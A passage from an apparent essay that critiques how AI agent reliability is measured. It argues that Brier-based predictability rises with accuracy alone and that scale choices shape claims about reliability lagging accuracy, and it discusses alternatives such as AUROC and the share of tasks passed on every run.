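Predictability has the opposite problem, because it can rise with accuracy alone. In the table, it always equals the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average of the penalty (confidence − result)² described earlier. An agent that states 90% confidence after every task scores 0.35 if it succeeds 20% of the time and 0.83 if it succeeds 80% of the time, although its ratings are equally uninformative in both cases. The agent at the bottom of the table, with 16.7% accuracy, scored 0.43 for predictability,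 and the one at the top, with 74.6%, scored 0.84. This difference accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in their overall reliability.

The scale makes a difference as well. Overall reliability was 0.69 for the bottom agent and 0.87 for the top one, which looks small next to a rise in accuracy from 16.7% to 74.6%. But the bottom agent was already at 0.69, so the top one had closed 58% of the distance to a perfect score. For accuracy, the figure is 70%. Reliability still lags on this comparison, though by much less than the raw figures suggest. (These are two ends of a ranking and not necessarily the oldest and newest models.)

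So the claim that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy depends on scoring choices that could reasonably have been different. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics and their way of separating reliability from capability are subjective. They also respond to the objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that never fails is consistent by definition, but reply that current models are far from that point and that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. This is a good reason to measure reliability, but it doesn't make the rate at which reliability improves comparable to the rate for accuracy.

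Two narrower findings hold up better. Agents still often fail to repeat a success, which the raw results show without any formula. On GAIA, agents have also made no progress in telling successes from failures. The scoring is unlikely to explain this, because AUROC does not automatically rise with accuracy, though it does become noisier as failures get rarer.

Other measures avoid some of these problems. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) rejects one common statistic for agreement between runs because it is unreliable when agents score near the maximum, and instead measures how much the scores for each case vary and how often that variation changes a pass into a fail. The share of tasks an agent completes on every run may be the most useful figure for deciding whether to let it work unsupervised. An agent that always fails scores zero on this measure, and agents A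 and B, which both average 80%, would score 80% and about 33% over five runs.
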